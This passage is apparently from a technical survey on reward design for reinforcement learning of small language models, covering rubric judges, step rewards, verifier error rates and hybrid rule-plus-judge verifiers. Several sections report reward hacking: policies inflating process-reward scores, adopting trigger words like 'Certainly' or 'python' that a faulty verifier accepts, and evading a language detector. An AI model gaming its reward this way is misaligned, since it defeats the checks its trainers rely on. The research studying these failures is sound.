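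Grading all the criteria in one call produced no clear gains and six clear losses. Four of the losses were with the 3B judge, which became more lenient when grading the whole list, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle. Measured against the majority vote of three larger models, verdicts from a single call were less accurate in seven of eight settings. The 20B judge lost only 0.4 points on average, which may be acceptable when most of the cost comes from the number of calls.

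Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7B policy and a 7B judge. Ratings and verdict-first prompts each did better on three of four test sets, and batching did better on two. Verdict-first prompts lowered one medical score from 53.3 to 49.8. The paper gives the best scores from any checkpoint and doesn't report how much they varied between runs, so these results add little evidence.

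### Ties within a group

A judge that gives many rollouts the same reward leaves GRPO with fewer differences to learn from. If a group of eight has rewards of 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once, 15 of its 28 pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the rest. It gets no signal from a uniform group, in which all eight rewards are equal. The next table shows the rates of tied pairs and uniform groups, averaged over both policies and both subjects for the first 80 steps of one run per setting.

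| Judge set-up | Tied pairs, 3B judge | Uniform groups, 3B judge | Tied pairs, 20B judge | Uniform groups, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set-up | 33% | 6% | 32% | 5% |
| Verdict, then critique | 39% | 10% | 31% | 5% |
| Verdict only | 40% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| All criteria in one call | 50% | 19% | 34% | 7% |

Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. This fits their better results with the 20B judge, but fewer ties do not reliably mean a better policy. With the 3B judge, verdict-first prompts produced more ties than the starting set-up but also the best policies. The most extreme case was the 1.7B policy trained on medical questions with verdict-only output from the 20B judge, where 69% of pairs were tied and 39% of groups were uniform. That policy still scored within 0.2 points of the starting set-up on both medical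 test sets.

A finer scale can also add noise. If a judge rates seven rollouts 7 and one rollout 8, the rollout rated 8 gets the same +2.65 advantage as a single correct answer in a group of eight, whether the extra point reflects better quality or an arbitrary choice. A high tie rate is therefore a reason to look at the judge's output, but choosing between set-ups requires training a policy and scoring it with a separate grader.

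### Rewards for intermediate steps

Standard GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so when a solution fails, a sound first step becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed. Scoring each step separately can distinguish the two. *DeepSeekMath* described a version of GRPO that normalises the step scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

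*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports the most favourable result in a very small model, a 0.5B policy trained on GSM8K. A program, rather than a judge, compared each calculation in the response with the steps in the reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for excessive length. All tokens received the same advantage, so the experiment mainly tests partial credit for the whole response rather than separate credit for each step.

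| Share of reward from steps | Share from final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points, such as the dip at 10%, are hard to interpret. The ten-point advantage of step rewards over answer rewards is larger, but it also comes from single runs. The reasoning seems to have got worse with step rewards. On 45 test questions, 22% of the step-rewarded policy's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded policy's. The step-rewarded solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. Mixing in 10% answer reward raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

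When no reference steps exist, the policy can be used to estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each rollout from a 1.5B policy into six segments and had the policy finish the solution four times from each of the five cuts. The share of correct completions estimates the chance of success at that point, and each segment's reward is the change in this estimate.

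After the same number of updates, this step reward was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO on MATH, but the extra continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the step reward made 50, and the step reward finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time it was 7.8 points behind. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced these deficits to 6.8 and 2.2 points. The step reward also trailed at equal tokens for other model sizes, by 8.0 points at 0.6B, 9.1 at 1.7B and 10.0 at 4B. These experiments are stronger evidence than the 0.5B result because they used several seeds and counted all the computation. They do not rule out sources of step scores that need less computation.

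A process reward model is one such source, since it can score a solution without generating continuations, but it also makes errors. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained 1.5B and 7B policies with step scores from such models. The simplest method multiplies a rollout's step scores, or takes the lowest, and uses the result as the whole reward. In their experiments, this led to reward hacking, with the process reward model's scores rising during training while the scores from a rule-based answer check stayed flat.

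*VeriGate* uses the rule-based reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses step scores only when every rollout fails. For the 1.5B model, 45.6% of MATH prompts produced no reward before training, and 39.9% still produced none after one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model.

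*VeriGate* could favour long solutions because it adds up the raw step scores before normalising them, whereas *DeepSeekMath* normalises first. Suppose a group has one rollout with six mediocre steps, each scored 0.5, and another with three good steps, each scored 0.9. Under *DeepSeekMath*'s method, the first step of the mediocre rollout gets an advantage of −4.24 and the first step of the good one gets +4.24. Under *VeriGate*'s method they get +1.51 and +1.14, so the opening of the longer, worse solution is reinforced more. Anyone who sums raw step scores should therefore log how many steps the policy writes.

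On open-ended tasks, a rubric judge can also provide credit for individual tokens. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, measured how strongly each token in a response influenced the judge's verdict, and divided the reward among the tokens accordingly. With a 1.5B policy, the method scored 55.0 on ResearchQA, against 53.9 for the stronger of two methods that give one reward per response, and it led that method by 3.8 points on HealthBench. With an 8B policy, it scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, against 65.9 for ordinary GRPO. Measuring each token's influence requires access to the judge's parameters, so a hosted judge that returns only text will not work.

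### Inferring the prompt from the response

Small models are often unreliable when asked to score a response. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, which gives them a different task. The grading model sees only the response and writes the instruction that most plausibly led to it. A program measures the word overlap between this guess and the real prompt using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The method needs no reference answer or rubric.

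Suppose the prompt was "Write a short polite reply confirming my dental appointment" and the model infers "Write a polite email confirming a dental appointment". Six words match, out of eight in the inferred instruction and nine in the prompt. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/9, and the reward is 0.71. If the policy had written about brushing teeth, the inferred instruction would share few or no words with the prompt, and the reward would be close to 0.

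Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with 270M to 8B parameters on RewardBench2, where the grader has to pick the best of four responses and guessing is right 25% of the time. The table shows average accuracy.

| Type of test | Score each response | Rank all four | Compare pairs | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 19.5% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 16.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
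| Precise instructions | 12.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 19.1% | 17.5% | 27.2% |

The paper reports that FLIP improved on the other methods by an average of 79.6%, but those methods mostly did worse than guessing. FLIP is good at detecting off-topic responses, but it was barely better than chance on factual accuracy and mathematics, and slightly worse than chance on precise instructions. Its weakness on factual accuracy makes sense, because a reply that confirms the wrong day still looks like an answer to the same prompt. Two of the 13 models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, did better at mathematics by scoring each response. Both reached 35.7% that way, compared with 29.4% and 31.0% with FLIP.

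FLIP also gave slightly better results than direct scores as a training reward. Wang and colleagues trained a 7B policy with GRPO on 12,000 real user prompts and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. The average was 62.3 before training. With a 1.7B grader it rose to 63.5 using direct scores and 64.6 using FLIP, and with a 4B grader it rose to 64.1 and 64.9. The largest difference was on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the policy trained with the 1.7B grader scored 78.0 using direct scores and 81.3 using FLIP.

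FLIP does not suit one-word answers, which contain too little information about the question, or prompts that the policy should refuse, where a response that reveals the request is not necessarily a good one. A policy could also raise its reward by repeating the prompt in its response. On RewardBench2, FLIP remained more accurate than the other methods when Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the prompt into a bad response. But that test used fixed responses, and a policy in training has many more chances to discover the trick, so anyone training with FLIP should at least check how much of each prompt reappears in the response.

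## Working out what reward errors do to training

An audit measures how often a verifier is wrong, but the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage in training. The damage depends on how often the policy is right and on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors shrink the reward for being right

Suppose a verifier rejects a share FN of correct rollouts and accepts a share FP of incorrect ones, and chance alone decides which. A correct rollout then earns 1 − FN on average and an incorrect one earns FP. If c is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one,

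expected reward = FP + (1 − FN − FP) × c

The first term raises every reward in a group by the same amount, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The slope, 1 − FN − FP, is the average difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect rollout. It equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is Youden's J. At J = 0.5, this difference is half what it would be with a perfect verifier.

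In the earlier group of eight with three correct rollouts, the correct ones had advantages of +1.29 and the others −0.775. If the verifier rejects one of the correct rollouts, the mean falls to 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The two recognised rollouts then get +1.73 each. The rejected one gets −0.58, the same as the five wrong ones, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. The total advantage of the three correct rollouts falls from 3.87 to 2.89, which weakens the push towards correct answers by 25%.

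Accepting one wrong rollout instead weakens the training signal for this group by about the same amount. Four rollouts get an advantage of +1 and four get −1, so the advantages of the correct rollouts add up to 3, or 77% of the original total. The two errors differ more when only one rollout in the group is correct. Rejecting it makes all eight rewards 0 and leaves no training signal, while accepting a wrong rollout alongside it gives both an advantage of +1.73.

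### When a policy learns, drifts or gets worse

Rad and colleagues used the same error model to derive an equation for p, the policy's chance of answering a prompt wrongly:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. J/σ is the average gap in advantage between a correct and an incorrect rollout. The last factor is close to zero when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong, so learning is slow at both extremes.

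Only J can be negative, so its sign determines how the share of wrong answers changes. The share falls when J is positive, shows no systematic change when J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate when J is negative.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit-test results. They used groups of eight, no drift penalty, and five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

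| J | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The results match the three regimes. They give less support to the paper's other claim, that random errors with J above zero change only the speed of learning, not the final result. When training stopped after 1,410 steps, the two policies at J = 0.3 had achieved only 40% and 22% of the gain seen with perfect verdicts. They might have caught up with more training, but the experiment doesn't show that.

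*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim on smaller policies, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, by adding random errors to GSM8K rewards and increasing the number of rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted despite much more compute. This does not refute the equation, because adding rollouts is not the same as adding training steps, but it suggests that a project with a limited budget should expect to lose some accuracy. A penalty on drift from the starting model makes the loss permanent even in theory, because the penalty balances the weakened reward and p settles above zero, at a level that depends on J.

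Small error rates can be nearly harmless in training. Hou flipped 10% of verdicts at random (J = 0.8) while training the 1B policy on GSM8K, and two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from perfect verdicts. With 30% flipped (J = 0.4), two runs kept 61% and 83%, though these were measured earlier in training and on different questions. Using the verifier with 10% errors to pick the best of 32 finished responses kept only 57% of the possible gain. A single false positive can decide which response is picked, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts.

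Hou also argues that group normalisation exactly cancels the average effect of the flips, because rescaling every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. But random flips change only some of the rewards in a group. In the worked group, one wrong rejection changed the advantages in a way that no rescaling could have. The averaging therefore better explains why so little was lost.

Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, where J is still 0.4.

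A Qwen maths model that improves under a noisy verifier has not necessarily learned from the verifier's verdicts. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

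### The same judge is less reliable for a weaker policy

Gupta and Joshi also report error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for a rule-based verifier and an LLM judge on MATH-500. The rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so its J is 0.90. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.50.

As with the invented judge earlier, precision falls when the policy is weaker. If the policy is correct 20% of the time, this judge accepts about 16.8 correct and 26.9 incorrect answers per 100 rollouts, so only 38% of the rewarded rollouts are correct.

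The table also gives the learning speed predicted by Rad and colleagues' equation, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect verifier. The calculation assumes random errors, large groups and error rates that stay the same as the policy changes.

| Policy's accuracy | Judge's precision | Learning speed with the judge | Learning speed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 23% | 94% |
| 20% | 38% | 40% | 93% |
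| 60% | 79% | 51% | 88% |

The judge's J is 0.50 in every row, but learning is less than half as fast at 5% policy accuracy as at 60%. When the policy is weak, false positives cause most of the variation in the judge's rewards. They increase the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the advantage of the few correct rollouts.

The same calculation helps explain why false negatives did less harm than false positives in the 3B experiment at J = 0.3. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the policy should learn at 52% of full speed with 70% false negatives, but at only 23% with 70% false positives. The measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively. The paper instead links the difference to its result for late training, where p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them. But that result would favour the verifier that makes only false positives, and in the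 experiment the verifier that made only false negatives did better.

If a verifier makes only one kind of error, the equation implies that false positives slow learning more than the same rate of false negatives when the policy's accuracy is below 50%, and less when it is above. A small policy usually starts well below 50% on hard problems.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The equation stops working when errors depend on what the policy writes, as they do with a reward for format alone. In Hou's 1B experiments, almost all of the base model's correct answers had the right format, but so did about 93% of its wrong ones, so a format check starts with a J of about 0.07. Training on this check raised the share of well-formatted responses to 97%, at which point the check could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Two runs kept only 30% and 16% of the accuracy gain.

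Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building them into an otherwise perfect verifier. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, then measured accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
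| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

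The systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could find another way to write a correct answer. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, if a verifier rejects every answer to one type of question, the policy cannot learn that type.

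Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising.

The two trigger words had different effects because they went with different ways of answering. After "Certainly", the policies usually worked through the sum as before. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that was almost always wrong.

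### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure how strongly a trigger is associated with correct answers by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated with true rewards, of the rollouts that contain the trigger. If four rollouts in the group of eight with three correct rollouts contain some phrase, and two of those four are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is (2 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.775)/4 = +0.26. If only one of the four is correct, it is −0.26.

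To test whether this predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo3-7B dozens of times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern. With a perfect verifier, the true reward reaches about 0.9.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
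| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase that tends to appear in correct answers becomes more common as they do. Eventually, nearly every response contains it and earns a reward, and accuracy levels off. A phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers can disappear if it is rare, because the policy gets more reward from answering correctly without it. If it is common enough, the policy learns to use the phrase before it learns the task. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeatedly restating its instructions.

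Measuring J before training would not have revealed this danger. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, so J started at about 0.86, close to the MATH-500 rule's 0.90. Because this verifier never rejected a correct answer, J could not fall below zero, but accuracy still collapsed. The three regimes apply only when errors are random.

The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and training was close to normal. A judge that makes a particular mistake only occasionally may therefore be much less harmful than one that makes it every time.

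The starting model also changes which errors are dangerous. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error did no harm. But it was already good at getting close to the right answer, and every tolerance for near misses except one part in 10,000 made its accuracy collapse. With that one, accuracy still levelled off early. The maths cascade that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 used the same tolerance, although near misses are probably more common in long decimal sums than in most maths problems.

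Using a perfect verifier for one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The experiments used simple sums with artificial errors, and a real judge may have several weaknesses at once.

### Errors that affect a whole group

Random errors can also differ in which verdicts change together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the set of short Python exercises. The reward was mainly the share of three tests that a program passed, and they flipped 10% of the test results in four ways.

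| Results that flip together | Best validation reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 4 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 6 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 2 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 2 |
| None, each result flips separately | 0.854 | 2 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses all its advantages, so its update points the wrong way. If this happens to 10% of groups, the other 90% outweigh them, and the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size. Flipping 10% of rewards independently affects more groups, about 81% at the group size of 16 used here, and can change which rollouts in a group look best. This may explain the lower scores, although two runs per setting are too few to be sure.

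The main sweep flipped whole groups at different rates. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The difference at 20% has a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured 0.6 points. The flips did not change the reward's 0.25 penalty for leaving out the code block, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from better formatting.

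Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so a group with reversed rewards would probably get correct rewards the next time. A wrong reference answer or a judge's blind spot causes repeated errors, which do not average out in this way.

They also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The 8B policy's validation reward peaked at 0.871 with a 30B judge. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the 4B judge had lower precision. Low precision may have caused the worse result, but there was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different policy's programs. As the policy with the 4B judge got worse, the judge's precision would have fallen even if its error rates had stayed the same.

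### Why noisy data can still be destructive

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary rule-based check that used wrong reference answers, taken from the same model's mistakes. When every reference was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems.

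Earlier work with such labels had found much smaller losses. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset used in that work and found that at least 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form.

On a prompt with a wrong reference, the check rejects every correct rollout and accepts every rollout that repeats the stored mistake. The true-positive rate is 0 and the false-positive rate is above 0, so J is negative for that prompt. If only 10% of references are wrong, J can still be high across the whole dataset, but training rewards the wrong answers every time it returns to those prompts. The policy learns these mistakes easily because it already tends to make them. The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with clean ones.

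The policy trained with every reference answer wrong still did slightly better than the untrained model when given one attempt per problem. Training with a reward for format alone did at least as well, so the gain probably came from learning to present answers properly. With several attempts per problem, the policy trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. At a 10% error rate, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points, and Plesner and colleagues measured 0.6, with an interval that includes 1.5. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but both losses are small. "Good enough" in one title refers to random errors at low to moderate rates, while the largest losses in the other study come from data in which every reference is wrong. Persistent errors need to be fixed by correcting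 the references, because longer training only repeats them.

Adjusting the rewards does not solve this problem either. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a correction that works if the error rates are known:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

For the MATH-500 judge, an accepted rollout would get (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Over many verdicts, correct rollouts then average 1 and incorrect ones 0. The correction rescales every reward in the same way, so ordinary group normalisation would cancel it. The method therefore also estimates what the standard deviation would be without errors. But the correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every prompt. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on data with 50% wrong references, supplying the true error rate, and found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO.

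### Precision or J

Gupta and Joshi list this choice as an open disagreement, citing Plesner and colleagues' advice to put precision first and Rad and colleagues' advice to maximise J. The case for precision is now weaker, because the revised version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* states that its results do not establish a preference for precision over recall.

The revision also explains why its experiment with unequal error rates was inconclusive. Each false negative rejected every response in a group, and each false positive accepted every response. Either error makes all the rewards in the group equal and removes the training signal, so swapping the two error rates has almost no effect on the advantages.

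Precision alone is a poor target. A check that accepts 10% of correct answers and no wrong ones has perfect precision, but its J is only 0.1. If the policy is right 20% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight answers would contain a rewarded one.

J is a better single number for random errors, but it gives both kinds of error the same weight at every stage of training. A strict rule that rejected half of all correct answers and accepted no wrong ones would have a J of 0.50, the same as the MATH-500 judge. Its recall would be similar to what Huang and colleagues measured for rules on general science. By Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy that is right 20% of the time learns at 67% of full speed with the rule and 40% with the judge. At 60% accuracy the speeds are nearly equal, at 53% with the rule and 51% with the judge. At 80% accuracy the judge is slightly better, at 46% against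 41% for the rule.

If two verifiers have similar J, the one with fewer false positives is therefore the better choice for a small policy that is wrong most of the time. Systematic errors strengthen the case, because the policy can often avoid a false negative by changing how it writes its answer, but may learn to produce responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Before training, it is worth checking the wrong responses that the verifier accepts for a shared phrase, format or type of mistake. If there is one, its frequency and conditional advantage in the policy's own rollouts give an early indication of whether training will make it more common.

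## Comparing a rule, a judge and both together on the same model

Rule-based checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and a common remedy is to have a judge recheck the answers the rule rejects. Several teams have trained the same policy with and without this recheck, which directly measures how much the rule's rejections hurt training.

### How the hybrid assigns rewards

In the hybrid design, the rule scores every rollout first, and those it accepts get a reward of 1. The training program sends only the rejected rollouts to the judge, usually with the reference answer. Rollouts that the judge accepts also get 1, and the rest get 0.

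In the dental-appointment example, which uses invented verifiers, the rule rejected 6 correct and 59 wrong rollouts out of 100. These now go to the judge. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it accepts 95% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct, accepted | Incorrect, accepted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 34 | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Judge | 38 | 9 | 95% | 81% |
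| Hybrid | 39.7 | 9.9 | 99% | 80% |

The hybrid rewards a rollout if either verifier accepts it, so it has the false positives of both. The 35 rollouts that the rule accepted keep their 97% precision, but the judge adds 5.7 correct rollouts and 8.9 wrong ones, which pulls overall precision slightly below the judge's own. Running the rule first saves judge calls and stops the judge from rejecting answers that the rule has already matched, but it doesn't protect against a lenient judge.

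If the rule accepts no wrong answers, adding a judge raises Youden's J only when

judge's false-positive rate < rule's false-negative rate × judge's recall

with both of the judge's rates measured on rollouts that the rule rejected. For the rule and judge that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500, the right-hand side is 0.104 × 0.838 = 8.7%, far below the judge's false-positive rate of 33.6%. If those rates also hold for rejected rollouts, the hybrid's recall would be 98.3%, but its J would be only 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the rule alone.

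Huang and colleagues used a stricter judge. On stored responses to problems from DeepScaleR, a maths training set, adding the 1.5B judge to Math-Verify raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

### Rule and hybrid rewards on a 7B policy

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, using GRPO with groups of eight. One judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no extra training for the task. The other, general-verifier, is a 1.5B model that its developers had trained to check answers. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the first two training sets, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for the third.

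| Reward | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid, judge without extra training | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

On DeepScaleR, the rule alone produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points that the better hybrid gained. The judge added the other 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. Training longer with the rule alone did not close the gap. A third judge, which the policy learned to exploit, brought the average to only 55.6.

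The judge's benefit was 5.1 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but 0.5 on GSM8K and 0.3 on OlympiadBench. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so an average difference of two points could partly be luck. The similar gain on Skywork-OR1 makes this less likely.

With general-verifier as the judge, the gap was 3.6 points on general science, compared with 2.0 and 1.9 points on the two maths sets. A larger benefit in science is plausible because Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers in that subject. But the science test, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions, so 3.6 points is about seven questions, and the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect.

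### Groups that the rule leaves without a signal

Xu and colleagues looked at how the rule's rejections slow learning. In their run with a 7B policy on 5,000 hard maths problems, two language models regraded the rollouts without changing the rewards. Early in training, the rule rejected all eight rollouts for about 50% of prompts. Under the regrading, all eight were wrong for only 35%. About three in ten of the prompts with every rollout rejected therefore had a correct answer among the eight but gave no training signal.

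Independent errors would rarely cause this when a group has several correct answers. If a rule had a 25% chance of rejecting each correct answer, it would reject all three correct answers in a group once in 64 times. But when the reference is a phrase such as "any odd number of participants", the rule may reject every correct answer to that prompt. The gap between the two sets of verdicts narrowed later in training.

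To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5B judge, TinyV, on 159,000 examples, half of them correct. It takes the question, the reference and the policy's answer as input and outputs only "True" or "False". In the hybrid, TinyV checks the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. The table compares the hybrid with Prime Verifier alone, for a general 7B policy and one specialised in mathematics.

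| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule | Qwen2.5-7B, hybrid | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The average gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points. Almost all of the general model's gain came from HardVerify-Math, the benchmark of answers that are hard to verify. The general model gained only 0.2 points on average on the other three tests. The maths model gained 1.6 points on those three, mainly because it solved about four more AMC questions.

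The training data also favoured the hybrid, because Xu and colleagues chose problems on which the rule had rejected correct answers. Prime Verifier graded the three standard tests, which may have favoured the rule, because a policy that had learned to write answers in forms that only TinyV accepts would lose points for correct answers. A language model graded HardVerify-Math.

TinyV added about 6% to the time per training step, compared with 25.7% for the judge used by Huang and colleagues. The hardware and response lengths differed, but an important reason is probably that TinyV gives a one-word verdict, while the other judge writes out its reasoning first. When Xu and colleagues tried a version of TinyV that wrote an analysis first, the trained policy was about as good, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

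### Estimating the rejections from a sample

A hybrid reward calls the judge for every rollout that the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends only about a tenth of the rejections to a small judge. The training program uses the verdicts to estimate the rule's false-negative rate, then uses that estimate to correct the policy's update after group normalisation.

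The estimate depends heavily on the judge's own false positives. The earlier check rejected 700 of 1,000 rollouts, of which about 35 were correct. A sample of 70 rejections would contain three or four correct answers, and a perfect judge would give an estimated false-negative rate of about 11%. A judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers would also accept about ten wrong answers in the sample, raising the estimate to about 31%.

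In a test where the rule's false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Gupta and Joshi do not give the size of the policy for these results. The gains are similar to those of the hybrids and required far fewer judge calls, but the experiments are too different for a direct comparison. Because the method uses an average error rate, it cannot identify which rejected answers were correct and reward them individually.

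### A rule that taught the policy not to answer

A rule's false negatives can do much more damage when the policy has a safer option than answering. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1, and an admission of not knowing 0. They trained one policy with a simple rule-based verifier and another with an LLM judge, then tested both on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark.

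| Policy | Correct | Did not answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Trained with the rule | about 0% | about 96% | 3.6% |
| Trained with the judge | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The rule produced the fewest wrong answers, but only because the policy stopped answering. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's ability to recognise partly correct answers and subtle errors. The rewards themselves suggest a simpler explanation. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, answering has a positive expected reward only when

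chance of being right × rule's recall > 50%

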